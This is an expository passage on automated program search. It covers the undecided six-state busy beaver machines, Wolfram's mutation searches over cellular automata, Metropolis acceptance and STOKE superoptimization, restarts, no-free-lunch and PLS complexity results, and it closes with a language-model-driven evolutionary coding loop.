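The sixth busy beaver number was still unknown in early November 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that the number of undecided machines fell from 964 on 8 September to 797 on 30 September and 608 on 30 October, counting equivalent machines once. Counted separately, 1,303 machines remained on 30 October. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) credits much of that month's progress to the growing use of AI solvers. The machine-checked proof behind the list of undecided machines was still partial.

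Even six-state machines that halt can be impossible to run to the end. The current record holder, which a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. People can show that such a machine halts only by finding rules that replace enormous numbers of steps at once.

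Such rules can also describe a machine exactly without revealing whether it halts. The best-known example is Antihydra, which the community identified in June 2024. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give its rules in terms of two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4:

- If b is even, a increases by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above zero, a decreases by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
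- If b is odd and a is zero, the machine halts.

The first few pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). If even and odd values of b are about equally common, a grows by half a unit per round on average and becomes less and less likely to return to zero. This is a good reason to expect that Antihydra never halts, but nobody has proved that even and odd values stay balanced. The sixth number can't be settled until someone proves whether this machine halts. Dos Santos and colleagues, working mainly at Google DeepMind, used an AI system to find and prove similar rules for eleven more undecided machines. Nobody knows yet whether any of the eleven halts.

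With more states, proving whether a machine halts can require solving a famous problem. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. They also cite a 748-state machine that halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZF cannot prove that it never halts. ZF also cannot prove how long the longest-running 748-state machine that halts will take, even though the list of 748-state machines is finite.

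## Changing one entry at a time, and what to do when progress stops

A local search, which improves one program by repeated small changes, never sees most of its program space. A complete list of the three-colour space would mean running 2.5 trillion tables, but Wolfram's local searches reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps by moving from one table to the next. The procedure from his Wolfram Institute essay comes down to four steps:

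1. Start from the null rule.
2. Change one randomly chosen entry.
3. Run the new table from a single red cell.
4. Keep the change if the pattern still dies, but no sooner than before. Otherwise undo it. Then return to step 2.

The list has no last step because nothing in the procedure shows whether it has reached the best table, so whoever runs it decides when to stop.

### Plateaus and jumps

Wolfram shows what happens to one table under each of its 52 point mutations. Quite a few leave the pattern unchanged. Others make it die sooner or never die, and only one makes it live longer before dying. A search that has reached this table would draw that mutation once in 52 tries on average, and would have about a 14 per cent chance of missing it in 100 tries. The real wait can be shorter or longer because the search also accepts neutral changes, which can make that mutation no longer helpful or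 make other mutations helpful.

A graph of the best lifetime so far therefore looks like an uneven staircase. In the run that ended at 51 steps, the lifetime stayed level for long stretches, one of them extremely long, and then rose suddenly, often because of a single mutation. During these plateaus, the search still rejects many candidates and accepts neutral changes, some of which alter the pattern without changing the step at which it dies.

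Wolfram repeated the search with 100 random sequences of mutations, and the graphs suggest that the search usually finds a longer lifetime eventually. But when a single run stops improving, we can't tell from the graphs whether it is permanently stuck or needs more time.

The procedure also works on other kinds of program. In *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, Wolfram applied it to Turing machines, starting from one that halts in every case and rejecting changes that made it halt sooner. One run reached a machine that halts after 95 steps. The jumps were much larger than with cellular automata, which Wolfram attributes to how little a Turing machine does at each step. Among machines with three states and three symbols, the longest run that ends takes about 10^17 steps. It is unclear whether local search could find that machine, partly because nobody could score it by running it.

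He also tried keeping the rule fixed and changing the starting row one cell at a time. Lifetimes grew, but mostly because the search extended a mechanism that the pattern already had.

### How a neutral change helps

A small example shows why a three-colour search that accepts only improvements gets no further than one mutation from the null rule. Here 0 is white, 1 is red and 2 is the third colour. If the first mutation sets the entry for 010 to 2, the lone red cell becomes a lone 2 and then vanishes.

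The row with the lone 2 uses three entries, 002, 020 and 200. Giving any of them a colour produces another lone cell, either a 2 or a 1 that turns back into a 2, so the pattern never dies. Changing an entry that the starting row uses gives a lifetime of one or two, or an endless pattern, so no single change gives a lifetime of three.

A search that accepts neutral changes can get there in two more mutations:

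| Change | Rows after the start | Lifetime | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 becomes 2 | 2, then empty | 2 | Improvement |
| 001 becomes 2 | 22, then empty | 2 | Neutral |
| 022 becomes 2 | 22, then 2, then empty | 3 | Improvement |

The neutral change adds a cell without making the pattern last longer. But two cells side by side form neighbourhoods that a lone cell can't, such as 022, and the next mutation uses one of them.

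Other neutral changes have no visible effect until much later. In the symmetric two-colour, range-2 space, for example, each mutation changes an entry together with its mirror image. Setting 00101 and 10100 to black doesn't change the null rule's pattern, because a lone cell never produces those neighbourhoods. Then setting 00010 and 01000 to black raises the lifetime from one step to three. Without the earlier change, this second mutation makes the pattern continue forever, and the search rejects it.

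The jumps can be very large when many such changes have built up. In this space, a single mutation can raise the lifetime from 1 to the maximum of 65.

Neutral changes also waste a lot of effort. One of Wolfram's runs in the symmetric space took 169 mutations to reach its final pattern, and many of them undid earlier ones. The shortest route takes only nine. On that route, the pattern first changes after six mutations and reaches its final form after three more. Wolfram could find this route only because the space is small enough to map completely.

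### Tables the search never reaches

The search can never reach some tables, however long it runs. One of the two symmetric patterns that Wolfram's search never produces is simple enough to analyse by hand. A single black cell becomes three black cells in a row, which vanish at the next step, so the pattern has a lifetime of two. To produce it, the table must output black for 00100 and for the mirrored pair 00010 and 01000.

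No accepted path leads there, as we can see by checking the tables that could come just before it. If the previous table had white for 00100, its first step would give two black cells with a gap between them, a pattern that lives for at least three steps. The last mutation would then shorten the pattern's life, so the search would reject it. If the previous table had white for 00010 and 01000, the lone cell would stay in place for ever, and the search would never have kept that table. Any other single difference either leaves the three-cell pattern unchanged or belongs to a table whose pattern lives longer or never dies.

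In the symmetric three-colour space, Wolfram found six unreachable patterns among 14,778. Reachability depends on the score as well as the space. In the symmetric range-2 space, the same two patterns are unreachable whether the score is width or lifetime, but many more are unreachable when the score rewards a width-to-height ratio close to 0.7.

Dropping the symmetry condition multiplies the number of range-2 tables by 4,096, but it also stops the search from making progress. Each mutation now changes a single entry. If a mutation turns one of the five entries with exactly one black cell from white to black, the new rule replaces a lone black cell with another lone black cell, possibly a little to one side. This repeats at every step, so the pattern never dies and the search rejects the change. Starting from the null rule, the search can only move among the 67 million tables whose patterns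 die at the first step.

Two of the five entries have to turn black together, so Wolfram started instead from a table that gives black for 00010 and 00100. Its pattern grows to two cells and dies at the second step. One mutation and any number of neutral changes can turn this table into ones that produce 94 different patterns.

Even with this better start, 984 of the 2,407 patterns that Wolfram counts in the resulting map are dead ends, some with very short lifetimes. He reports that only about 0.007 per cent of random mutation paths, or roughly one in 14,000, lead to the 308-step maximum.

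### Larger steps and greedier ones

Changing two entries at once is an obvious way to get unstuck from the null rule. The full range-2 space has 465 pairs of entries to change, and two of these pairs give a finite lifetime of two steps. One produces Wolfram's alternative starting table, and the other produces its mirror image. Those odds are high enough for a random search to get started.

The number of neighbours to test rises quickly with the number of entries changed at once. A three-colour table has 52 neighbours that differ from it in one entry, 1,300 that differ in two and 20,800 that differ in three. Most of the additional neighbours are no more promising than the first 52.

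Wolfram also tried changing several entries at once in the symmetric range-2 space, accepting a step only if it lengthened the pattern's life. With two changes at a time, the search reached fewer patterns than the usual procedure, but much faster, because it spent no time on neutral changes. With up to three at a time, it reached only 37 tables, which Wolfram considers a fairly representative sample of the space. In the symmetric three-colour space, a search that accepted only improvements got two steps from the null rule with single changes and much further with pairs.

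A larger step can combine a change that has no effect yet with the one that brings it into use. It helps less when an improvement requires five or six other changes first.

Another remedy is to score every neighbour and move to the best one, instead of taking the first acceptable mutation. This takes 52 evaluations per step in the three-colour space, and Wolfram found that the search can still get stuck, in effect trying the same thing repeatedly without success. Except when neighbours tie, the best-neighbour rule always makes the same choice from a given table. Random choice sometimes takes a smaller gain, which may lead to a part of the space with more room for improvement.

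### Accepting a worse program

If every route to a better program passes through a worse one, the search has to accept a loss. Wolfram allowed the lifetime to fall by one step and saw no dramatic effect, but this allowance can still help in particular cases. For example, a search stuck at a lifetime of one in the full range-2 space could turn 00010 black. This would make the pattern endless, which Wolfram scores as zero, so the search would lose only one point. It could then turn 00100 black and reach a lifetime of two.

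Instead of a fixed allowance, the Metropolis rule, which Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953, sets a probability that depends on the size of the loss. It is usually written for a cost, a score that the search tries to lower. The probability of accepting a change is

min(1, exp(−β × increase in cost))

where β is a positive number chosen in advance. The search always accepts a change that lowers the cost or leaves it the same. If a change raises the cost, the search draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the change if the number is below the probability.

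To apply this to lifetimes, take the cost to be the lifetime with a minus sign. Going from 50 steps to 48 raises the cost by 2. With β = 0.5, the probability of accepting the change is exp(−1), or 37 per cent. The choice of β makes a large difference:

| Increase in cost | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.7% | Practically never |

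The search accepts almost any change and becomes a random walk when β is very small, and it behaves like Wolfram's procedure when β is very large.

The exponential form also means that splitting a large increase into smaller ones doesn't raise the chance of accepting it. With β = 0.1, the chance of accepting five increases of 10 in a row is 0.7 per cent, the same as for a single increase of 50. To make the five smaller increases, the search must also happen to propose the right five changes.

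Simulated annealing uses the same formula but raises β during the run, so the search moves freely at first and gradually becomes less likely to accept a change that makes the program worse. The name comes from the slow cooling of metal, and 1/β corresponds to the temperature.

### STOKE and machine code

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) applied the Metropolis rule to the task that Massalin had tackled by listing programs in order. Its system, STOKE, looks for faster versions of short pieces of loop-free machine code. Massalin had to limit her search to 10 to 15 kinds of instruction, while STOKE chose from a large subset of the nearly 400 on a 64-bit x86 processor. STOKE's programs had up to 50 instructions.

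Each candidate differs from the current program by one random change. Half the time, STOKE replaces an operand, such as the register that an instruction reads. Otherwise, with roughly equal probability, it replaces an operation with another that takes the same kinds of operand, swaps two instructions, or replaces a whole instruction, sometimes with an empty slot. STOKE keeps β at 0.1 throughout.

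The cost is the sum of two parts, one for wrong answers and one for running time. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives each part a weight, and the weights determine how much extra speed offsets an error. STOKE measures wrong answers by running the candidate on test inputs, 32 by default, and counting the output bits that differ from those of the original program. It adds penalties for faults such as reading undefined memory. For running time, it adds up the instructions' typical delays, because timing every candidate properly would take too long.

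Counting wrong bits gives the search partial credit, which Friedberg's pass-or-fail score did not, but the way STOKE counts them mattered a great deal. Suppose the correct answer is 1111 in a particular register, and a candidate leaves 0000 there and 1111 in another register. A strict count gives four wrong bits, the worst possible result, although the candidate has computed the right value. STOKE looks for the closest match in any register and adds a small penalty if it is in the wrong place. When Schkufza and colleagues compared the two counts on their main test, the search with the strict count did only slightly better than random search in the time that the search with the more forgiving count took to find a correct program.

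Speed matters as much as guidance because the search needs a huge number of trials. Each second, STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests but fewer than 100 formal comparisons of two programs, so it used the formal comparison only on candidates that passed every test.

STOKE also drew the random number p for the Metropolis rule before running the tests. This number determines the highest cost the search will accept, which is the current cost minus ln(p)/β. If the current cost is 40, p is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the limit is about 46.9. STOKE could then stop testing a candidate as soon as its errors passed the limit. On the main test, this nearly tripled the number of candidates it tried per second.

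That test was Montgomery multiplication, a piece of arithmetic from the encryption library OpenSSL. The code multiplies two 64-bit numbers and adds two more to the 128-bit product. STOKE began with 116 lines of unoptimised code and found an 11-instruction program that was 16 lines shorter than the output of the compiler gcc at its highest standard setting and ran 1.6 times as fast. The compiler's version built the product from four smaller multiplications, while STOKE's used a single instruction for the whole multiplication. STOKE's program was also slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand for OpenSSL. Schkufza and colleagues believe that no faster program for this function exists on the processor, but their search can't show this because it covered only part of the space.

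Accepting worse programs was not enough to produce this result. An early version of STOKE reliably turned unoptimised code into something as good as the compiler's output, but seldom matched expert code. To get from the compiler's algorithm to the expert's by small changes, it would have had to build the new algorithm beside the old one, with the value of the cost function rising throughout, and then delete the old one. The Metropolis rule allows this, but the probability is so low that the search would almost never do it.

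Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages. Searches in the first stage started from random instructions and scored programs only on correctness, so they could find algorithms unlike the original. Searches in the second stage started from correct programs and scored both correctness and speed. Each stage had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

Starting from random instructions worked only when a partly correct program earned partial credit. It failed on three of the 25 bit-manipulation tasks in a standard collection. One of these tasks is to round a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit on each test. That program scores well, but it contains nothing that a correct program could build on. On all three tasks, STOKE could still improve the original code directly,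 and its results matched the compilers'.

### Starting again

When a search stops making progress, the remedy that takes the least computation is often to abandon it and start another. In *Adaptive Restarts for Stochastic Synthesis*, Koenig, Padon and Aiken (2021) worked out when restarting helps. They studied searches like STOKE's and found plateaus much like those in Wolfram's runs.

In one small example, the goal was a program that combines a number x with a copy of x shifted by one bit, using the operation OR. The search spent most of its time among programs that return x. Many programs do this, including x itself, x OR x, and x OR 0, and they all have the same cost. The version x OR x is one change away from the goal, because shifting one of the two copies completes it, while plain x is at least two changes away. The cost doesn't reflect this difference, so the search drifts among these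 programs until it happens to make the right change.

On many tasks, most runs of the search finish fairly soon, but a few reach parts of the space where they take orders of magnitude longer. Suppose half of all runs finish within 1,000 steps and the other half need a million. Letting every run finish takes about 500,000 steps on average. Stopping each run after 1,000 steps and starting again takes about 2,000, because the search needs two attempts on average.

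Restarts don't always help. If a search on a plateau has the same small chance of escape at every step, a long wait doesn't indicate a problem, and restarting loses the progress made in reaching the plateau. Koenig and colleagues found that standard restart schedules could slow the search in such cases.

Their own method gives more time to the runs with the lowest cost so far. On 1,600 tasks, about 1,000 of them from code in a Linux distribution, it was between 1.7 and more than 10 times as fast as searching without restarts, and up to 5.5 times as fast as a well-known schedule that ignores the cost. It solved 97 per cent of the tasks at least once in 50 attempts. The searches with restarts generally did best when they accepted fewer changes that raised the cost than the search without them, presumably because restarting gave them another way to escape from bad regions.

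### Populations and crossover

A population of programs can combine parts of its members, which separate runs can't do. Wolfram tested this with crossover, which joins the beginning of one rule table to the end of another. He kept the offspring that didn't score worse and filled the rest of the population with randomly chosen parents. A population of four three-colour tables stopped changing after nine steps. Populations of 25 and 50, run for 500 steps, gave results that were not substantially different from those of mutation alone.

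Houghton got a much larger effect from a population in a similar model, but the comparison shows that crossover was not the main cause. Each simulation held 100 three-colour tables, and three schemes differed in how they grouped and scored them:

| Scheme | Groups | Score of a group | Median best lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation only | 100 single tables | The table's lifetime | 40 |
| Breeding | 25 groups of four | Sum of the four lifetimes | 48.5 |
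| Cooperation | 25 groups of four | Longest of the four lifetimes | 149 |

In every generation, the simulation replaced the lowest-scoring group with offspring of the highest-scoring group. In the two schemes with groups of four, each entry of a new table came from one of two parents at random. A new table then had a three-in-four chance of a mutation, though a third of those mutations left the entry unchanged. Breeding and cooperation ran for 5,000 generations. Mutation alone replaced only one table at a time, so it ran for 20,000 generations. Every scheme therefore created about 20,000 new tables per trial. The medians for breeding and cooperation come from 100 trials each.

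The gap between 48.5 and 149 is wider than it looks because long lifetimes are rare. In a sample of ten million random tables, lifetimes above 48.5 were about 13 times as common as lifetimes above 149. Longer runs improved the results with cooperation but not with breeding. In 18 trials of 12,500 generations, the median with cooperation rose to 276.5.

Houghton's results are compatible with Wolfram's. In both models, breeding alone added little to mutation, and the large gain came only when Houghton scored a group by its best member. When a group is scored by the sum of its four tables' lifetimes, it does best if all four lifetimes are long, and near-copies of one successful table soon take over. In a typical breeding trial, 97 of the 100 tables ended with the same lifetime, 52 steps. Under cooperation, where only the best member counts, one long-lived table can keep three others in the population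 even if they are much worse, and these can carry changes that become useful later. In a typical cooperative trial, only 29 tables ended with the same lifetime, 167 steps, and the population contained many more distinct tables.

Like the Metropolis rule, cooperation lets worse programs survive, but it also keeps the best one found so far. It is still uncertain how far the advantage extends, because Houghton tested one kind of automaton and did not search systematically for the best settings of any scheme. Houghton also didn't compare cooperation with independent searches that used restarts and the same 20,000 tables, so the experiment doesn't show whether cooperation would beat that simpler remedy.

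## What the search can and cannot guarantee

Before starting a search, a person may want to know whether the space contains a program that meets the goal, whether the search will find one, how long that will take, and whether the program it returns will be the best. A method can guarantee one of these without the others. For example, trying every program in a finite space is certain to find the best one eventually, but the space may be too large to search in full.

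| Method | Settles whether a solution exists | Reaches a solution if there is one | Limit on the time | Shows that the result is the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every program in a finite space | Yes | Yes | Number of programs × time for each | Yes |
| Listing programs by length, with no maximum | Only by finding one | Yes | None known in advance | Only that it is the shortest |
| Levin's universal search | Only by finding one | Yes | Depends on the unknown program | No |
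| Local search | Only by finding one | Not always | None that is useful in general | No |
| Local search with random jumps | Only by finding one | With probability approaching one | Only an average, often enormous | No |

The table assumes that the evaluator scores every program correctly. It does not cover whether a program that passes a set of tests is also correct on all other inputs.

### How the score sets the time

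The same local search can be fast or hopeless depending on how candidates are scored. Suppose the goal is a specific string of n bits. Each trial flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. This is Wolfram's procedure applied to bits, and *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) calls it randomized local search.

Let the score count the correct bits, and let the search start with none correct. When w bits are still wrong, a trial picks one of them with probability w/n, so the next improvement takes n/w trials on average. Flipping a correct bit lowers the score, and the search undoes it. The average total is therefore

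n/n + n/(n−1) + … + n/1 = n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

For n = 20 this is about 72 trials. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) links the sum to the coupon collector problem of how many random coupons a person has to draw to complete a set of n. Starting from a random string, with about half the bits correct, only reduces the average to about 58 trials, according to a formula Doerr and Doerr derived in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (2013). The saving is small because most of the trials are spent on the last few bits, and the very last bit takes 20 trials on average.

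Now let only the exact string score 1 and every other string 0. Until the search succeeds, every change is neutral, so it keeps them all and wanders at random. Write t_j for the average number of trials it takes to get from j correct bits to j + 1. With probability j/n, a trial flips a correct bit instead. The search then has to regain that bit, which takes t_(j−1) trials, before it is back where it was. So

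t_j = 1 + (j/n) × (t_(j−1) + t_j)

which rearranges to t_j = (n + j × t_(j−1)) / (n − j), starting from t_0 = 1. For n = 20, t_10 is about 7 and t_18 is about 55,000. The last step, t_19, takes 1,048,575 trials, or 2^20 − 1. Adding all the steps gives 1.11 million, in agreement with the general formula that Doerr and Kelley (2024), in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, proved for scores of this kind.

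Starting with 19 of the 20 bits correct saves only about 6 per cent of the trials. The next trial has a one in 20 chance of reaching the target. Otherwise it moves the search further away, and the score doesn't show which direction leads back. For n = 100 the two averages are 519 trials and about 10^30, and since the searcher is the same in both cases, the difference comes entirely from the score.

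Doerr and Kelley's formula also covers a wider target, where a string scores 1 if it has at most a certain number of wrong bits. For n = 20 and a start with no correct bits, it gives these averages:

| Wrong bits allowed | Strings that score 1 | Single-bit search | Blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,111,000 | 524,000 |
| 1 | 21 | 62,800 | 47,700 |
| 2 | 211 | 7,660 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 1,530 | 776 |

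Blind search here means trying strings in random order without repeating any. If s of N strings are acceptable, it needs (N + 1)/(s + 1) trials on average. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives this formula. The single-bit search is slower in every row, partly because it returns to strings it has already tried. Small changes help only when the score shows which ones to keep.

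### The no-free-lunch theorem

A cleverer searcher could not find the exact string any faster on average over all possible targets. This is a special case of a result that Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved for search in general in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

The theorem concerns a finite set of programs and score functions that assign each program one of a finite set of scores. A search is rated using only the sequence of scores it has seen after a fixed number of evaluations. For any such rating rule and any number of evaluations, any two search methods earn each possible rating on the same number of score functions. The two methods therefore have the same average performance if all score functions have equal weight. The theorem counts only evaluations of programs that a method has not tried before, and it ignores computing time.

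If every possible function from programs to scores is weighted equally, the scores already seen provide no information about the scores of untried programs. Among the functions that agree with the scores seen so far, an untried program has each possible score equally often, so no way of choosing the next program is better than another.

Igel and Toussaint also give a sharper version that covers smaller sets of score functions. If the functions in a set have equal weight, all methods perform equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that rearranging the scores a function in the set assigns to the programs always gives a function in the set.

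Four functions on the two-bit strings give one string a 1 and the other three a 0. This set is closed under permutation, so the theorem applies. Whatever order a method tries the strings in, it finds the 1 on its first trial for one function, on its second for another, and so on, for an average of 2.5 trials. A score that counts correct bits gives the target 2, the opposite string 0 and the other two strings 1 each. These scores can be arranged in 12 ways, but only four of the arrangements count correct bits for some target. The other eight give a 0 to a string one bit away from the string that scores 2. Without those eight, the set is not closed under permutation, so the theorem does not apply and a method that moves towards higher scores can have an advantage.

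The theorem rules out any claim that one search method beats the others on all problems. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of a method that always moves to worse scores when the goal is to find good ones. Over all score functions, it wins as often as a method that moves to better scores, if each win is weighted by its size.

But the evaluators that people use are programs of ordinary length, so they come from a tiny and unusual part of the set of all score functions. Listing a function that gives each 20-bit string a score of 0 or 1 takes 2^20 bits, and fewer than one such function in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter. Igel and Toussaint show that limiting how much the score can change between neighbours is enough to break the condition, if the limit excludes the largest possible jumps. Limiting the number of local optima also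 breaks it, if the limit is below the largest possible number.

Wolfram's three-colour automata have structure of this kind. A single red cell dies at the first step if three entries of the table are all white, which is true of one table in 27. Of the null rule's 52 neighbours, 46 share its lifetime of one step, whereas only about two would if the lifetimes were shuffled at random among the tables.

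Wolpert warns that the structure in real problems does not by itself justify any particular method, because it may be the wrong kind for that method. He also regards arguments from short descriptions as an assumption about which problems occur, not as a refutation of the theorem. That seems right, but a person can check the assumption for a given space, and the count of 46 neighbours is a small check of this kind. The theorem leaves open how well a method suits a given kind of structure, which is usually what a person choosing a method needs to know.

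### When the climb itself is too long

A search that accepts only improvements can never return to an earlier program, so in a finite space it must eventually stop at a local optimum. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, point out that such a search can fail in two ways. It can stop at a local optimum when a better program exists elsewhere, which is the well-known failure, or it can take exponentially long to reach any local optimum.

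Eight strings are enough to show how a climb can become needlessly long:

| String | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each string differs from the next by one bit, so a search starting at 000 can climb through all eight in seven steps. It could also go straight from 000 to 100, the only local optimum. With n bits, the same pattern allows a climb of 2^n − 1 steps. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) discusses a classic example of such a climb, the Klee–Minty cube.

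Moving to the best neighbour solves the example in one step, but it is not fast on every problem. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez studied landscapes with a single peak where the bits depend on one another in a fixed order, so that each bit has a preferred value once the bits before it are set. Choosing improvements at random and simulated annealing are both fast on all of these landscapes, but always choosing the largest improvement takes exponentially many steps on some.

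On other landscapes, no choice of uphill steps makes the climb short. Suppose the strings on the path 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 score 1 to 5 in order, and the remaining three strings score 0. The two ends differ by only two bits, but the climb between them takes four steps because each string on the path has at most one better neighbour. Mathematicians call a path a snake if only consecutive strings on it differ by a single bit. Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*, cites a proof that snakes of at least 9/64 × 2^k strings exist for k bits. With 20 bits, that is 147,456 strings, whereas a climb takes at most 20 improvements when the score counts correct bits.

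A snake needs an elaborate score function, but long climbs also occur with much simpler ones. Kaznatcheev and Volgering built a score by adding up terms that each depend on at most three bits, with the bits arranged in a chain of groups of eight. From one start, every uphill path is exponentially long. Yet a method that reads the formula and works along the chain, group by group, can find the best string efficiently. The difficulty here comes from climbing, unlike that of the exact-string score, which no method can make easy.

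In 1988 Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined a class of problems called PLS (polynomial local search) to study how hard it is to find a local optimum by any method. For a problem in PLS, a computer can quickly produce a starting candidate, score any candidate, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the candidate's size. The hardest problems in the class are called PLS-complete, and a quick way to solve any one of them would give a quick way to solve every problem in PLS.

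Artem Kaznatcheev applied this theory to biological evolution in a 2013 preprint and then in a 2019 article in the journal *Genetics*. The preprint, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, uses the NK model, where each of n genes contributes an amount to fitness that depends on its own state and the states of K others. If K is 0, evolution reaches the peak in at most n improvements, but if K is 2 or more, finding a local peak is PLS-complete. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares this difficulty to a mountain turned into a maze.

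Some NK landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. This is proved outright, but it applies only to processes that climb one mutation at a time. If some problems in PLS have no quick solution, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved, then no process of any kind can quickly reach a local peak on every NK landscape.

Both conclusions concern the worst case as n grows, so they do not show that typical landscapes, or any particular one, are hard. Kaznatcheev chose the worst case because biologists had no sound basis for saying what a typical landscape looks like. In the studies he reviewed, the largest fully measured landscape had six genes. In Wolfram's experiments with automata, most runs kept finding longer lifetimes. This suggests that the worst case was not the usual one there, but a few hundred runs in small spaces are limited evidence.

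Kaznatcheev's 2026 paper gives a condition that guarantees a short climb. Suppose k of the n bits can interact in any way, but once they are fixed, each of the others contributes independently. Always choosing the largest improvement then takes at most 2^(2k) × (n − k + 1) steps. With 100 bits, this is 1,584 steps if k is 2, but about 95 million if k is 10. The rapid growth with k is partly unavoidable, because in some of these landscapes every climb from certain starting points takes at least 9/128 × 2^k × (n − k) steps.

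The search can also shorten the climb by first scoring m random strings and starting from the best of them. About 2^n/m strings are better than that one, so the climb has at most about that many steps, and each step requires scoring up to n neighbours. The total, m + n × 2^n/m, is smallest when m is √n × 2^(n/2). For 20 bits, about 9,200 evaluations are enough on average to reach a local optimum on any landscape, including the snake. For 100 bits, a computer that scored a million strings a second would need about 700 years. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* cites a proof that no method that uses only the scores can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

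### What random jumps add

Occasional jumps to a completely random program remove the problem of unreachable programs. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, every trial has at least a probability p of producing a program that meets the goal. The probability of missing it t times in a row is then at most

(1 − p)^t

which approaches zero as t grows. With unlimited time, the search therefore succeeds with probability approaching one. If the goal is the best program in the space, the search also has to keep a record of the best one it has seen, in case it moves away again.

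This guarantee comes entirely from the jumps. It would still hold if, between jumps, the search always moved to the worst neighbour it could find, so it is not evidence in favour of the method.

The guaranteed search time is also long. If only one of the 2.5 trillion tables in the three-colour space meets the goal, and every trial is a random jump, a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes about 3/p trials, or 7.6 trillion. At a million tables a second, that is 88 days, while trying every table once takes 29. If only one trial in ten is a jump, the guaranteed time rises to more than two years. Small changes may find the table much sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

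Some searches instead flip each bit independently with probability 1/n, which usually makes a small change but can produce any string. If all 20 bits are wrong, the chance of correcting them in a single trial is (1/20)^20, or about 1 in 10^26. This is a far weaker worst-case guarantee than drawing one of the million or so strings at random, which has about a 1 in a million chance of success per trial. Random restarts and larger mutations can still help in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from tests on actual problems.

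### What a failed search shows

If an enumeration covers the whole space and finds no solution, it proves that the space contains none. Wolfram's enumeration, for example, showed that no program in its space had a lifetime of 300 steps. A solver proves the same thing if it shows that its conditions contradict each other, but not if it runs out of time. An unfinished enumeration can still be useful if it tries programs in order of length, because it rules out every program shorter than the one where it stopped.

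Random sampling supports a weaker conclusion. If t independent random draws contain no solution, we can be 95 per cent confident that solutions make up less than about 3/t of the space. After ten million failed draws, the three-colour space could still contain about 760,000 successful tables.

A stalled local search does not even give an estimate of this kind, because it visits only programs close to its path, which are not a fair sample of the space. Most of Wolfram's three-colour runs that aimed for a lifetime of exactly 50 steps got stuck, even though the space contains many tables with that lifetime.

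Such a search can show at most that the program where it stopped is a local optimum, meaning that no neighbouring program is better, and to show this it must check every neighbour. Random mutation is a slow way to do so. A three-colour table has 52 neighbours, and trying them all takes about 236 random mutations on average, by the coupon-collector sum, compared with 52 if the search goes through them in order.

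Neutral changes may still lead to an improvement. Wolfram's rule with eight unused entries has 6,561 versions that produce the same pattern, and each has 36 mutations that change a used entry. Scoring these 236,196 additional tables takes about four minutes at a thousand a second. This check could still miss improvements that depend on a neutral change that alters the pattern but not its lifetime.

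Repeated failures also let us estimate an upper limit on how often the method succeeds. If 50 independent runs of a million trials each all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that such a run succeeds less than about 6 per cent of the time. This figure applies only to that starting program, score, step limit and way of making changes, so a report of the failure should state all four, along with the number and length of the runs.

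## Letting a language model propose the changes

STOKE proposed changes at random and compensated by testing them quickly. In an evolutionary coding agent, each changed program is written by a language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Each change takes far longer to produce, but the model can take account of what the program does and how well it scored. The evaluator still determines which programs are kept, so as long as it is sound, a bad suggestion wastes only time and money.

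### One round of the loop

A person supplies a description of the task, an evaluator and a first program, which can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. It picks one stored program to change and a few others as examples, favouring those with high scores.
2. It builds a prompt, the text that the model receives, from these programs, their scores and the task description.
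3. The model writes a new program, or a list of passages to replace and the code to put in their place.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The agent stores the program with its score and returns to step 1.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate a round with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows the current program, with an accuracy of 0.862, and an earlier one with 0.796. In the sample reply, the model increases the classifier's building blocks from three to six, changes the training algorithm, and explains why both changes should help. Changing one symbol of the program at random would probably have stopped it from running.

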